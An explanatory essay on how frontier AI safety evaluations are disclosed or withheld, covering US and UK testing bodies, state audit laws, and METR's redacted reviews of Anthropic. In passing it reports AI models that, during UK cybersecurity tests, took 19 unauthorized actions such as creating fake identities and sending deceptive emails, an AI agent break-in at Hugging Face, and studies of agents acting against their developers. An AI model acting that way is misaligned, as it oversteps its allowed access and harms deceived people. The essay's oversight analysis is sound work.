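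The pause was still in effect on November 8, 2026, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the center had stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking why in August. By then the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. One director had lasted days and the next a few months. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence.

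The center's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which makes it harder to assume that the government can understand everything it receives. It is also unclear what the government would do with a bad result. In September, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration had not explained how it would check compliance. The center's confidential work may still be good, but readers can no longer judge it from the results.

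### The unpublished White House framework

The June executive order also asked officials to write a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. In August, the White House showed the framework to a small group of companies and told them it would not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the framework would set rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and that the order made the process for measuring advanced hacking skills classified.

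Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people familiar with the meetings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework appeared to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A source told Nolan that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", although both terms help determine which models it covers. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency makes that decision.

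The government is withholding both the rules and the findings of the review. The worry about gaming can justify keeping test questions secret, but it hardly applies to the definition of a covered model or to who gets early access. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. Some parts of the framework may well reveal sensitive methods, but officials could remove those and release the rest.

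In September, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right had signed a letter asking for publication. They included Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favor less regulation. The signers argued that secrecy would reduce public trust and could entrench the largest developers, since makers of open models did not know the rules. R Street's Adam Thierer called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted a civilian agency to do the work, where it "can be seen and questioned".

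Secrecy may also undermine the review. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer their models because they knew too little about the process. If so, the government would receive fewer findings.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages in mid-September, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that the administration had declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

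### Britain's testers and "Guardrails for growth"

The UK AI Security Institute has continued to publish through the same period. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, cited results from May showing that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is more than a fivefold increase each year. The newest models were ahead of that trend. Banks and hospitals can use a figure like this to judge how fast they need to improve their defenses, while attackers gain almost nothing they can use.

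The institute has also published an embarrassing finding about its own work. Nolan reported that two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity tests in July, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. On November 29, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about companies using AI to build their next models. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* by Byrne (2026), an MP who questioned him. The government published the letter as promised.

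Publishing does not guarantee that the institute will have models to test. It had tested more than 30 by October 2025, when Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described its work with developers as voluntary. But Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that an earlier committee of MPs had found that the institute could not get access to some developers' models before release. In September 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model (*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). A company could withhold a model to avoid publicity, though no public evidence shows that this was Anthropic's motive. Confidential reviews would remove that reason, but a company could still refuse for others.

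Parliament has had trouble getting answers too. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that the institute took almost two months to respond to a meeting request, then offered a date when members were unavailable. Published test results do not replace questioning by Parliament, because the institute chooses what goes into them.

The committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, took up the problem of access in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's work but stresses that the institute is not a regulator. The MPs found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government's safety assessment differs from the company's. They identified ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims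 and the absence of evidence before release that a model is safe.

Closing those two gaps would give the government more findings and more reliable ones, but would not settle who else may read them. The committee wants a government accountable to Parliament to decide which risks are acceptable. MPs can hold ministers to account for those decisions only if they can see at least the verdict and the main evidence behind it, whether in public or in a confidential briefing.

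## Publishing frontier audits with parts removed

The usual compromise between publishing an audit and giving it only to government is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a redacted report and a regulator or other trusted reader gets the full text. Its weak point is that a company free to choose the redactions could remove an embarrassing result and call it a trade secret. Whether tiered disclosure protects the public depends on who decides what to remove, who can read the full text, and whether readers of the public version learn what is missing.

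### Audit reports under state law

California came close to requiring tiered disclosure in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. From 2026, the bill would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, with any redactions needed to protect public safety, trade secrets and other legally confidential information. The state attorney general could have requested the unredacted report, and so might have found a failure that the developer had redacted. The unredacted copy would have been exempt from California's public-records law.

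Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them, so the veto is not evidence against the audit provisions.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does not require audits. Large developers must publish a safety framework, but the law does not require anyone outside the company to check that they follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Reports of serious incidents, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, go confidentially to the state's emergency services office.

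Illinois revived the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026. From January 1, 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law. A first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million, and later ones as much as $3 million.

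| Bill | Outside audit | What the public gets | What state officials get |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yearly from 2026 | The redacted audit report | The unredacted audit report, on request |
| SB 53 | None | The developer's framework and summaries of its own risk assessments | Confidential incident reports and summaries of internal risks |
| SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | A summary of the audit and the redacted report | The same redacted report, plus confidential incident reports and summaries of internal risks |

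The Illinois arrangement is weaker than it looks because state officials have no right to the full audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that one chamber sent to the other, also lets officials request the auditor's report "with redactions" on the same grounds as the published version, so they would see no more than they could read on the developer's website.

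Another clause in the engrossed text exempts any unredacted audit report held by officials from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently thought officials might sometimes have one. A developer might hand it over voluntarily, or the attorney general might obtain it in an investigation. But officials would first need a reason to suspect the redacted version.

Under the bill, state emergency officials already receive confidential reports about risks inside the company, and must restrict them to staff who need them. A developer can argue that each extra copy of a full audit increases the chance of a leak, and that a state emergency agency is a poor place to store instructions for defeating a model's safeguards, but this is less persuasive when the same officials already handle the confidential risk reports. Legislators could have sent the full audits through the same channel.

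Illinois requires the published version to describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The EU's Digital Services Act gives this information only to regulators. Readers in Illinois would know, for example, that a passage on cybersecurity was missing, but they could not tell whether the description was fair. The auditor could tell, but the developer may bind the auditor to confidentiality.

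The audit is also narrower than its name suggests. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own published framework. A developer that promised only easy tests and ran them all could get a good report.

### Verdicts and evidence

Researchers disagree about how much of an audit the public needs. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, argues that public transparency is not enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They would give auditors deep, secure access to a developer's non-public information, and outsiders would learn how rigorous the audit was from one of four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest level is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous checking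 meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

Financial audits work roughly this way. Investors read the auditor's opinion and the company's accounts, but hardly any see the auditor's working papers. They can rely on the opinion partly because accountants share detailed standards for what the accounts should contain.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI safety does not yet have such standards. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, but she was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so an auditor's verdict on them is worth little. She wants evaluators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators were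 not lying, but they could form their own view of the hard scientific questions.

Cotra expects this to let companies copy each other's safety practices, which they find hard to discuss privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists who stand to gain less from fast progress could also take part in setting standards, and readers could tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. An assurance level is less useful for judging evaluators, because an auditor can have excellent access and still reason badly about the evidence.

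Competitors can learn about more than safety from a published audit. An account of how one company monitors its AI agents mostly helps others monitor theirs, but evidence about how AI speeds up a company's research might show others how to speed up their own. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to negotiate some redactions to protect intellectual property, and that perfect transparency is not possible.

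How much can be redacted from an audit without making it useless depends on its subject. Whether a developer ran the tests it had promised is a fairly factual question, so a reader of an Illinois audit might reasonably accept just the verdict, the method and a short explanation. But experts who see the same data can disagree about whether AI is about to make research much faster, because that is a matter of judgment. A verdict on such a question without its evidence is closer to an expert opinion than to an audit in the ordinary sense.

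### Negotiations over the right to publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks.

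The talks were about embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The companies feared that these evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. One proposal was to have employees observe the evaluators, and another was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once.

The fear is reasonable, since evaluators cannot forget one company's training methods when they move to the next. But both precautions have drawbacks. Employees may speak less frankly about a safety problem when a colleague is watching the evaluator. If evaluators can work with only one company at a time, they will find it harder to compare companies, and fewer of them will be available when few people have the necessary skills.

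Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. The companies also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that fights every redaction may worry that it won't be invited back, even if its contract gives it the full right to publish.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions that protect confidential information. A right to approve a report gives a company more power than a right to redact it, because withholding approval can block the evaluator's conclusions as well as the evidence. An approval right is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. Redactions are compatible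 with the promise if they leave the conclusions intact, though a company could still remove most of the reasons for them.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, such as information about computing and training. The evaluators would see that material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions about it.

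### METR's reviews of Anthropic

By then, METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer who has both can judge whether the cuts mislead the public, but Illinois officials may lack this check.

A later review shows why the evidence matters even when the conclusion is right. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed in May, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion. The report cited a small, poorly framed staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Someone told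 only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not have known about these problems. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

Redactions took out little of importance in a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk that AI agents inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes, states that no company removed anything important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. A statement like this places almost no burden on a company and helps readers judge how far they can rely on the published text.

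The statement for METR's next large project at Anthropic was very different. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work lasted eleven weeks, ending on October 29, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

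METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the removed material was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers."

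METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers could examine part of the evidence because METR published an analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. On this evidence alone, readers could conclude that the speedup was modest or that the pace had nearly tripled, depending on how skeptical or worried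 they already were.

METR had seen more than it could publish. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, that could stop research from speeding up further. METR had observed none, but the public has to take its word for that. This matters for policy because a government would respond differently to a one-time jump than to an acceleration with no obvious limit.

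METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain about it. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but it could not easily describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Cotra had written in September that a careful reader could interpret METR's earlier report, on OpenAI agents' break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, about as well as she could, but the redactions meant that this was not true of the November report.

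Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If faster AI research is dangerous, teaching other companies how to do it adds to the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a given redaction served without seeing the removed material. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

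### The two versions of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic also gave METR the private version of its own August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its research had sped up a good deal because of AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

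According to Brinsa, METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false. But readers would probably have pictured a number well below two, and would not have known that Anthropic itself had doubts.

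The doubt is hard to defend as a trade secret. A competitor learns little from hearing that 1.97 might really be 2.1, while a regulator may care a good deal. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of the discrepancy only because METR had read both versions and could publish its view of them.

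### Parliament's request for the full report

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth*, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Anthropic refused on December 4. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

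In a reply written the same day, also titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but pointed out that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Anthropic's stated reason does not apply to that request, because a committee of MPs does not build AI models. The company could still worry that the report would leak or that other legislatures would ask for the same access. It could also doubt that MPs have the expertise to interpret evidence on which METR's and Anthropic's own researchers disagreed. Those concerns might justify limiting access to a few members and a technical adviser in a secure room, or giving the report to the UK AI Security Institute to brief MPs. If no public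 body may read it, the only people outside Anthropic who can check the redactions are the evaluators who agreed to them.
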